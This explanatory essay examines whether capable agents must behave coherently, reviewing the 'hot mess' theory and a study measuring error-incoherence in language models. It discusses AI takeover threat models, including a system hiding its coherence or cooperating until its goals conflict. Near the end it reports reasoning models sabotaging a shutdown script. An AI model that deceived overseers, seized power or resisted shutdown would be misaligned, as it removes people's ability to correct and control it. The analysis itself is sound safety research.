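# Whether High Capability Requires Coherent Behaviour, and What Incoherence Means for Agency

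## The question and the meanings of coherence

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, coherence is how well an agent's choices, beliefs and aims fit together. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or a computer program. Theorists disagree about whether an agent that can do many difficult things must also be coherent.

People who think high capability requires coherent behaviour usually argue that incoherence is wasteful. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, argues that an agent whose choices conflict will waste resources, for instance by spending money on taxis that take it round in a circle. Anything that makes the agent more effective, whether training, repair by its programmers or its own reflection, should remove such obvious losses. The article allows that the argument might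 not apply to some unusual designs, but its default expectation is that no human could predict a large inconsistency in a powerful agent. A related argument is that advanced AI will tend to be "goal-directed", which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Those who doubt that high capability requires coherence point to people, who are very capable yet break their resolutions, want incompatible things and change their minds partway through. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces human values to natural selection, which gave organisms layers of internal guides to action, such as the sense of taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. He argues that no physically possible computer could compute a single function scoring every realistic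 option. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) test the bolder idea that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence grows. A small 2023 survey of researchers' impressions seemed to support this idea.

The answer affects what to expect when an advanced AI system goes wrong. Hägele and colleagues contrast two kinds of failure. A system might steadily pursue a goal its makers never intended, and might seize power to achieve it, or it might fail erratically, in ways that serve no goal and would look more like industrial accidents. Coherence also affects trust. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that people can't rely on an agent if they can't tell from its choice in one situation what it will choose in a related one, even if each choice looks reasonable by itself.

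### Agency, belief and desire

Philosophers have a further reason to care, because the usual account of agency assumes that an agent's attitudes make sense together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. In Davidson's early version, the reason consists of a desire and a belief. If a woman buys a ticket to Cardiff, for example, her desire to visit Cardiff and her belief that the ticket will get her there together explain the purchase. Davidson's causal theory adds that the desire and the belief must cause the purchase in the right way. Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, treat intentions as a separate kind of state, because a plan that someone makes in January can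 guide what she does in June.

Now suppose the woman tears up the ticket an hour later, buys another, and tears that up too. An observer can invent a new desire for each act, but these desires soon stop explaining anything. The philosophical half of the problem is how incoherent something can be in this way and still be an agent. This problem may not arise for every agent. Some philosophers hold that simple organisms are agents but have no mental representations, and so no beliefs or desires as the standard theory understands them. If these philosophers are right, coherent attitudes could at most be a condition of intentional agency.

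### Capability, preference and utility

Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, whatever it wants and even if it wants nothing. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) similarly treat agency as independent of intelligence in systems built on large language models. They object that the usual tests of AI agents, which largely count completed tasks, confuse the two. The objection has some merit, because an agent can finish a day-long task only if it keeps at it for a day, so a test built from such tasks measures persistence as well as skill.

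A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok considers Cardiff more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a view popular among economists defines preferences by behaviour, so whatever a person picks is what she prefers. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so either the judgement or the choice can go wrong without the other.

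Utility is a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an option. It need not measure pleasure or money. The encyclopedia's example uses three holiday destinations. If a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best, any three increasing numbers can represent that order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 100.

To find out how far apart the cities stand in her estimation, Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries. Offer her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. Adjust the probability of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1,

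u(Bangkok) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

The sum on the right is the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4. An agent that maximizes expected utility always takes the action for which this average is highest. This traveller would give up Bangkok for a standby ticket with a four in five chance of Cardiff and a one in five chance of Amsterdam, because on the original scale the ticket's expected utility is 0.8 and Bangkok's utility is 0.75. She would keep Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff were only two in three.

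Nobody can calculate expected utility over a whole life. The classical picture assumes an agent with unlimited computation that searches an exponentially large space of possible courses of events. *Math for AI safety* (2026) counts this assumption as a serious drawback. Most theorists are therefore interested in a weaker claim, that a capable agent would behave *as if* it maximized expected utility. Whether it would depends on whether its preferences obey a short list of axioms, however it arrives at those preferences.

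### Four things "coherence" can mean

Writers on AI use "coherence" for different measurements. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) states that coherence improves with the scale of language models and with explicit training, and also that current models fail to hold a stable persona through long sessions. These statements are compatible because much of the evidence for improvement concerns how well a model's preferences agree with one another, while the persona failures concern consistency over time. Hägele and colleagues instead measure how much a model's attempts at the same task vary. Four senses of coherence need separate names, and the traveller, now planning a long journey, can fail in any one of them while keeping the other three.

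Choice consistency means that an agent's choices all fit one ranking of the options, or one utility function. Suppose the traveller picks Bangkok over Amsterdam for the weather, Cardiff over Bangkok for the fare, and Amsterdam over Cardiff for the museums. No ranking fits these choices, because each city loses to one of the others. Yet she gives the same answer whenever the same pair comes up. She considers one pair at a time and forms no view about the others while she does, so she never holds contradictory views. She also completes the trip once she has bought a ticket.

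Ajayi and colleagues require a coherent agent's preferences to carry over to closely related cases. It is not enough that some ranking fits a handful of the agent's past choices, because such a ranking is easy to find. If an agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, then except in unusual cases it should still prefer Cardiff when Cardiff gets better, for example because a friend there offers a free room. An agent that switches to Amsterdam at that point fails the requirement.

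Repeat consistency means giving the same response each time the same problem comes up. On three mornings, the traveller looks at the same timetable and chooses the night train, then the early flight, then the night train again. If she ranks the two equally, all three choices fit her ranking. This variation is harmless, because either connection gets her to Cardiff and none of her beliefs or intentions conflict. Variation is harmful when she adds up the journey time and gets a different wrong total on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues distinguish such scattered errors from errors that are the same every time, and they call the scattered share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

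A broken information screen at the station might display "Platform 4" whatever anyone asks it. Its error-incoherence would be zero because its responses never vary, but it would have almost no capability. High repeat consistency is therefore no sign of intelligence or of a goal.

Persistence means that an agent's actions over a long stretch keep serving the same goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat, so that the car gets far in neither direction. A single traveller can lack persistence too, if she heads for Cardiff for a week, turns towards Bangkok on Monday, and turns again the Monday after. Her choices may still fit a single utility function because, as AI Impacts points out, any history of behaviour fits a function that rates that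 exact history above every other. If what she most wants is to change course every Monday, she is choice-consistent even though she never reaches Cardiff. She can also respond to the same situation in the same way each time, and drop each old intention completely before she forms the new one.

Choice consistency and persistence rule out behaviour only once we specify which goals count, such as reaching a particular city. Otherwise, changing course could count as her goal, as could anything else, so any behaviour would satisfy both. Boddy and Joseph's "goal persistence" includes changing strategy when the first approach fails, as when a traveller takes the bus because the train is cancelled.

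Attitude coherence means that an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together at a time. The traveller lacks it because she intends to be in Cardiff in June and believes she must apply for a visa today to get there, but does not intend to apply today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes the same pattern in a shopper who intends to buy groceries and believes this requires getting on the bicycle now, but does not intend to get on it. The traveller has not yet made a choice that contradicts her ranking or given two answers to one question. If she notices the problem at lunch and applies, everything she does that spring can still serve the journey.

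The fault is in the combination of attitudes, and an observer can recognise it without knowing whether Cardiff is worth visiting or what the visa rules are. The goals need not be decent, so a murderer whose means match his ends is coherent in this sense. Attitude coherence overlaps with choice consistency if the traveller holds all three of her circular preferences in mind at once, because her attitudes then clash even before she acts, and acting on them would make her choices clash too.

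None of the four senses requires simple tastes. The traveller may want warm weather, old churches, cheap food, few flights and a visit to an aunt, with exceptions for rain. Her choices fit one ranking if she trades these things off at steady rates, for example by paying up to twelve euros to save an hour on any leg of the trip, even though her route could look muddled to an onlooker. They no longer fit if she pays twelve euros to save an hour on one leg and refuses to pay five on the next, when nothing else is different.

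Heylighen would object that the rates do not exist. He argues that real decisions involve more criteria than anyone can list, and that nobody could set exact weights even for a list of 24. This is a good reason to doubt that any agent, human or artificial, stores a complete utility function and consults it. It is a weaker objection to the as-if claim, which concerns only the pattern of the choices. Still, each extra goal adds a rate that the agent must keep constant, so an agent with many goals has more chances to be inconsistent.

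### What capability and agency might require

With the senses apart, the dispute becomes two questions. Which kinds of coherence does capability require, and which does agency require?

The claim that high capability requires coherence has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no agent could be highly capable without a given kind of coherence. In the weak version, capable agents only come under some pressure towards it. AI Impacts defends only the weak version for choice consistency, and adds that the pressure may often be too slight to matter. Showing that inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage does not by itself show that powerful agents will be consistent.

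The answers for capability and for agency may also differ. A route-finding program that gave a different wrong route each time would be useless, so it needs a good deal of repeat consistency to be capable, whether or not it has goals. The traveller who has forgotten her visa form is planning poorly this morning but is still an agent.

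## The claim that more intelligent agents are less coherent

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which says that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. "Hot mess" is American slang for a very disorganized person. Sohl-Dickstein meant that intelligent agents undermine their own efforts and pursue goals that conflict or change over time. He, Hägele and colleagues later tested a version of the theory on language models.

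Sohl-Dickstein objected to one step in a familiar argument that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person or institution, would lead to disaster if its goal differed even slightly from what people want, because it would be extremely effective at achieving that goal. For example, a paperclip company's AI might overthrow governments because that was the way to make the most paperclips. He replied that this conclusion depends on the assumption that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", or much more coherent than any human or human institution. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they do not pursue goals that coherently. The language models of the time did not either. When they did something unexpected, they almost never had a clear goal that competed with their instructions. Their behaviour was usually ill-conceived,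 and a small change in the wording of a request could alter it.

If he is right, a superintelligent system that failed to do what people wanted would probably not pursue any other goal consistently either. He also thought this incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests.

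Kraus (2023), in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, doubts that most alignment researchers assume supercoherence. He imagines giving the US Congress, a notably incoherent body, the power to achieve almost anything it wanted, and thinks it would still effectively pursue the intermediate aims that help with most goals. If so, the argument for disaster requires only moderate coherence, and evidence against supercoherence does little to weaken it. Kraus also points out that a very clever, supercoherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it was.

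### The survey

To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. One listed well-known machine learning models, another non-human organisms, a third famous people, and a fourth institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then sorted the resulting 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them. Each rater judged only one of the two qualities, so that nobody would think about how they were related.

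The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein told them to judge capability and to try to ignore how effectively the entity used its intelligence. The second group received one question phrased in three ways, which Hägele and colleagues reproduce: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as an attempt "to optimize a single fixed utility function", how closely it fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

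Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's ranks. Among living creatures (including people), among organisations and among machine learning models, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. Kraus describes the correlation as strong for creatures and models and moderate for organisations.

Comparisons between categories were messier. At the same level of estimated intelligence, raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures. At least one rater rated every organisation smarter than every individual human because organisations consist of humans. A commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an online discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, noticed that only two of the five intelligence raters placed the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree.

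The intelligence raters mostly agreed with one another, but the coherence raters disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein thought the negative relation held despite this disagreement, because it was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the average ranks. He conceded that the disagreement should make people suspicious about what the coherence question had measured. This is a serious problem because the average can be stable even if each of the six raters judged a different quality, which would make it hard to say what the average measures.

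He called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive, because they were the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. He also allowed that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent agents examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. Perhaps people already do this when they form organisations with a mission.

Sohl-Dickstein wanted later studies to replace impressions with measurements. To measure intelligence, researchers could use a person's IQ or the computing power used to train a model. For coherence, he suggested identifying a resource that limits an animal or institution, such as food, time or money. Researchers would then estimate how much of it goes to activities with no direct link to survival, reproduction or the institution's mission, though they would have to decide whether play counts as waste.

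The choice of entities may also have produced part of the result. One commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suspects this happened with the organisations, because an organisation can become notable through either intelligence or coherence. Imagine 400 organisations, 100 in each of four groups: clever and coherent, clever and incoherent, dull and coherent, and dull and incoherent. Half of the clever organisations and half of the dull ones are coherent, so the two qualities are unrelated. But suppose nobody has heard of the dull, incoherent ones, so they are left off the list. Half of the clever organisations on the list are coherent, compared with all of the dull ones. Even perfect raters would then find a negative relation between intelligence and coherence that does not exist among organisations in general.

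Famous people might show the same effect. The volunteer who listed them was also uncomfortable naming anyone widely considered stupid, so the list started at about average intelligence. The explanation works less well for plants and animals, since intelligence and organisation do not explain why oak trees, for example, are well known.

### The argument from complexity

Sohl-Dickstein also had a theoretical reason to expect the trend. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a system's behaviour. More intelligent systems are more complex, and complex systems are harder to control, so they have more ways to break the constraint. The constraint should therefore become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent.

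As with choice consistency, the strength of the constraint depends on which goals count. The first premise is clearly true if only simple goals count, such as making as many paperclips as possible. But if a goal can include a thousand things that people care about, a lot of messy-looking behaviour will satisfy the constraint.

Hägele and colleagues give a more mathematical version of the argument. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. In the space of all dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero". Roughly speaking, a system picked at random would have no chance of being one of them, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly ½. They argue that making a model optimize a fixed objective gets harder as its abilities broaden, because the range of its possible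 states and actions expands. They add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique, replies that almost every interesting property has measure zero. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, but language models do both because training them is nothing like picking a system at random. This reply seems right. The measure-zero claim also applies only to perfect optimizers. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly ½, but a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of it. Similarly, an agent that pursued one goal nearly all the time would not be a perfect optimizer, but it would be coherent enough for most purposes.

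Hägele and colleagues conclude only that nobody should expect AIs to act as optimizers "without considerable effort". According to the critique, AI companies are making a considerable effort, because they want systems that can reliably solve hard problems over long periods. The rarity of optimizers therefore shows that coherence needs a cause, but it doesn't show that coherence declines as intelligence grows, because the process that produces the intelligence might produce coherence too.

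The second premise is that complex systems have more ways to go wrong. Suppose each part of a system has a 1% chance of working against the system's goal on any given day, independently of the other parts. On about 90% of days, no part of a ten-part system will work against the goal. For a hundred-part system, the figure is only about 37%.

This calculation assumes that no part corrects the others. A company that hires auditors becomes more complex, but its departments may contradict one another less. Sohl-Dickstein himself wondered whether internal rules let companies pursue a more coherent goal than their employees could alone. But many real-world actions are irreversible, as Hägele and colleagues point out, so an agent often can't undo its random errors and they accumulate.

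The third premise, that intelligence brings complexity, is plausible as a claim about behaviour, since a person can do many more things than an amoeba. But a commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that complexity has drawbacks, which for humans are outweighed by the power it gives them over their environment. Sohl-Dickstein similarly suggested that evolution may preserve extra intelligence only when an animal uses it to survive and reproduce, which could explain why raters considered animals more coherent than machine learning models of similar intelligence. He added that evolution does not always favour coherence. For example, peacocks' tails help individual males win mates but may leave the species as a whole worse off.

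Another commenter expects a similar pressure on AI, because less coherent systems will struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the marketplace, and possibly in training. These pressures are imperfect, but they weaken the argument. More intelligent agents probably are more complex, but much of their extra complexity exists because it helped them, their ancestors or their designers achieve something. Such complexity is less likely to interfere with an agent's goals than complexity added at random.

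### Many goals, self-defeat and the observer

The survey's coherence question also combined two different qualities, having a single well-defined goal and not undermining one's own goals. A town council that runs schools, buses, parks and a swimming pool has many goals, but it doesn't defeat them unless it does something like paying one department to plant trees and another to dig them up. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thinks the question's phrases about a single utility function and a self-consistent set of goals make people imagine an agent that wants something specific and well defined. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. Only the phrase about self-undermining behaviour clearly applies to the council that digs up its own trees.

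If most raters were thinking about the number and variety of an entity's goals, the survey result is unsurprising, because intelligent agents can pursue more things. They can also be perfectly choice-consistent, provided they trade their goals off at steady rates. Self-defeat, by contrast, is a failure by the agent's own standards. The same commenter describes a person who repeatedly makes a commitment and abandons it without learning that this approach doesn't work. The survey doesn't show whether intelligent agents do this more often, because each rater gave one ranking for all three phrasings.

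Some cases fall between the two. Another commenter imagines someone learning theorems from a textbook without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics. She can solve more problems, but her knowledge is less integrated. Nothing she has learned works against anything else she knows, so she has become less unified without becoming self-defeating. The commenter also considers Google more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. Examples like these are probably the best support for Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis. They suggest that growth often outpaces integration, though they don't show that it must.

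An agent's behaviour may be well organised in ways an observer fails to see. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand less of what crows do. Several commenters in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* develop the point. One suggests that raters treated an entity as coherent if it was simple to describe, whether or not it pursued anything. An oak tree is simple to describe, but it would not pull a lever to get water when it needed some.

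Another commenter compares a person who runs the heating with a window open on a cold day to a thermostat that does the same. Both waste the same heat, but an observer is likely to see only the person's waste as incoherence, because she could have closed the window, whereas the thermostat just seems limited. Intelligent agents have more options, so they have more opportunities to fall visibly short of their best.

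A better test would change an agent's surroundings and check whether it still obtained what it had been pursuing. A rat that learned to press the lever would do well on this test, and the oak would fail it. The raters' order might partly reverse, but nobody knows, because the alternative explanations are as untested as the hypothesis. The commenter who proposed the heating example also thought it less clearly relevant to comparisons between different people or organisations. The survey is weak evidence that intelligent entities behave in a less unified way, and almost no evidence that they are more self-defeating.

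### Effectiveness despite incoherence

Suppose that the hypothesis is true and intelligent agents really do work against themselves more. They could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged this, and proposed that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently:

effective capability = total capability × coherent fraction.

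In a made-up example, the simpler of two agents has a total capability of 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, while the more intelligent one has a total capability of 100 and applies only 30% coherently.

10 × 0.8 = 8

100 × 0.3 = 30

The more intelligent agent wastes 70 units and is still almost four times as effective. Its coherent fraction would have to fall below 0.08 before the simpler agent overtook it. In general, an agent with ten times the total capability of another is more effective unless its coherent fraction is less than a tenth of the other's. We can therefore infer little about effectiveness from a finding that coherence falls with intelligence unless we also know how fast it falls. The survey can't show this because ranks give only an order, and the gap between first and second place might be tiny or enormous.

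The formula may also penalise incoherence twice. One commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* asks how anyone could know that estimates of an agent's power don't already include the effects of its incoherence. A score based on completed day-long tasks, for example, already reflects persistence, so multiplying it by a coherent fraction would penalise a self-undermining agent again. The formula makes sense only if total capability means what the agent could do if all its efforts worked together, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

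The same commenter thinks the formula also leaves out much of what matters to weaker agents. By some measures a person is far less coherent than an amoeba, yet people constantly kill amoebas, often without noticing, when they pour bleach down a drain. Capability that an agent fails to apply coherently can still do damage. Lauro Langosco, whom Kraus quotes with approval, would rather ask how much a system influences its environment than whether it is a hot mess.

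An intelligent agent might have good reason to remain somewhat incoherent. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that becoming more coherent takes effort that the agent could spend on its other aims. In the made-up example, suppose the more intelligent agent uses 10 of its 100 units to become more coherent. It has 90 left, so its coherent fraction must rise from 0.3 to more than a third before it gains anything. A rise to 0.5 would increase its effective capability from 30 to 45, but a rise to only 0.32 would reduce it to 28.8.

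## Repeat consistency: do models fail the same way twice?

Sohl-Dickstein's survey recorded people's impressions of coherence. In January 2026, he, Hägele and three colleagues published a measurement. They gave language models the same problems dozens of times and checked how far the mistakes agreed, so the study tests repeat consistency only in errors. Consistent errors could be a sign of an unintended goal or a false belief, while scattered errors probably serve no goal.

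### Splitting error into two parts

The method comes from statistics. Suppose a bathroom scale shows 71 kg and then 75 kg for someone who weighs 70 kg. The average reading is 73 kg, so the scale has a *bias* of 3 kg. Each reading is also 2 kg away from that average, and the mean of these squared distances, 4, is the *variance*. The mean squared error is (1² + 5²) / 2 = 13, which divides exactly into the two parts:

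error = bias² + variance

13 = 9 + 4

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error = 4 / 13 ≈ 0.31

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on all of them and divide by the total error. A value of 0 means the error is identical every time, and a value of 1 means the answers scatter around the right one with no consistent lean. Statisticians usually split error into bias and variance to find out how much a model's predictions would change with retraining. Here the trained model stays fixed, and the variation comes from randomness in its output and sometimes from changes in the worked examples placed before the question.

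The same arithmetic works for multiple-choice questions if the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. The following figures are an invented illustration, not results from the paper. On a question with four options, a right answer has an error of 0. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because it puts a 0 where there should be a 1 and a 1 where there should be a 0. A model that is right half the time therefore has an average error of 1.0. If its mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options, its average answer puts ½ on the right option and ⅙ on each of the others, so

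bias² = (1 − ½)² + 3 × (⅙)² = ⅓

The remaining ⅔ is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.67. The table compares this model with three others.

| How often the model is right | Where its errors fall | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | evenly on three options | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 90% | evenly on three options | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| 90% | all on one option | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.90 |
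| never | all on one option | 2.0 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |

The model that is right 90% of the time varies much less than the one that is right half the time, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias is lower by an even larger factor. How its errors are spread across the wrong options hardly affects the score. When all the errors on a question fall on one wrong option, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy on that question, so this model would still score 0.90. A high value therefore shows only that a model doesn't make its mistakes every time, not that the mistakes differ from one another.

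When a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its error on that question is entirely bias, which can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a small model is right 90% of the time on one question, with its errors spread evenly, and always gives the same wrong answer to another. Its error-incoherence over the pair is 0.187 / 2.2, or about 0.08. A larger model is right 95% of the time on the first question and always right on the second, so its error-incoherence is 0.97. Yet the larger model's answers are more consistent on the first question and equally consistent on the second.

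For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a different measure of error, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. This measure combines repeated answers by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. They report similar patterns with squared error.

The logarithmic measure ties error-incoherence to accuracy even more tightly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that when each answer is a single letter, the combined answer is almost entirely the letter the model picks most often. If that letter is right, the bias nearly vanishes and all the error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on made-up answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for error-incoherence, the maximum, while a model that gave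 one particular wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that split its answers equally among the three options scored 0.940.

### The name

The measure was originally named "incoherence", which many readers took in its everyday sense. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the name extremely misleading because it suggests muddled thinking or self-defeating behaviour. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that the name had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the subject. He listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The version Hägele and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, uses "error incoherence".

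The new name is an improvement, and *From drift to hot mess failures*, a proposal for testing the reliability of AI agents, adopts the author's narrower description. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower quantity combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Variation can also be deliberate. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random, and a novelist who asks a model for plot ideas ten times wants different ones. This does little to weaken the multiple-choice and coding results, since those tasks have fixed standards of success, but it limits how far the measure can extend to other kinds of behaviour.

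### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. All of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench, where automatic tests check each fix. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each problem. For GPQA and MMLU, the models gave three answers after each of ten sets of worked examples. For SWE-bench, the researchers compared the pattern of passed and failed tests with a perfect score. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no target answer,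 so for those they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or, in the software tasks, took more actions. This held for every main model and kind of task, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

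Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considers the result trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect more consistent misbehaviour. But a hard question can also lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, in which case difficulty increases bias.

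To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. The same happened on SWE-bench when they divided attempts by the number of actions.

The structure of the questions could still explain this result. Suppose one option has a quick argument in its favour and the other three can look right only after a long one. Anyone's short attempts would mostly end in the first option, and their long attempts would spread over all four. The pattern would then come from the question rather than the model. So although longer reasoning is correlated with less consistent answers, the comparison doesn't show that thinking for longer makes a model less consistent. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate what causes the correlation.

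Another of their results suggests that it doesn't. Some developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models go back and correct themselves. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long attempts. Plausibly, an attempt often runs long because the model is already in difficulty.

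Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence far more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For the invented model that is right 90% of the time with its errors spread evenly, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.187 to 0.047 and error-incoherence from 0.93 to 0.78. Averaging 32 would cut error-incoherence to about 0.30. This remedy suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has deleted a database can't average that attempt with others.

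### Larger models

If the hot mess theory is right about language models, larger and more capable models should be less consistent. The evidence for this is much weaker. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but tended to be higher on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. In two other families, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

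The paper's summary emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments on size, coherence stayed the same or improved. For example, larger Gemma 3 models had lower error-incoherence on four of the five groups of questions. The objection is fair, although the summary also stated that the effect of size depended on the experiment. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and conclude only that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce error-incoherence.

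Graham and colleagues also analysed the original data using four other measures: how evenly a model's answers were spread over the options, how often two of its answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often the model got a question wrong that it usually got right. In all three families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA.

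The larger models were more repeat-consistent, including on hard questions. This is compatible with rising error-incoherence, because a model can make fewer errors of both kinds while its consistent errors fall faster. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to study the type of error separately from the amount. But as the invented examples show, the ratio tends to rise with accuracy even when nothing else about the errors changes. The size results therefore give little support for the idea that capability makes models erratic. They fit an ordinary picture of learning, in which a model goes from getting a problem wrong every time to getting it right sometimes, and later every time.

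### A model trained to pursue a goal

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a model learns what to aim for before it learns to get there reliably. They used a simple program that moves in fixed-length steps towards the bottom of a mathematical function shaped like a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 runs of this program and trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each next step. Each trained model then produced its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

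Larger models ended up closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long series of steps. If powerful AI develops in the same way, its failures should come more from pursuing the right goal unreliably than from having the wrong goal.

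*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, since they got stuck partway down and nothing suggests they were heading somewhere else. A commenter answers that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that only the strength of that evidence is in doubt.

The evidence is also weak because the models always chose the most probable next symbol, so a model that started twice from the same point would take the same path both times. The variance in this experiment is the spread between paths from different starting points. It measures how evenly a model performs across situations rather than whether it does the same thing twice.

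### Answers that contradict each other

Some variation between answers is harmless, because a question may have two reasonable readings or the model may have no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues give an example from Schlatter and colleagues, who found that reasoning models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later showed that most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected might have a similar explanation.

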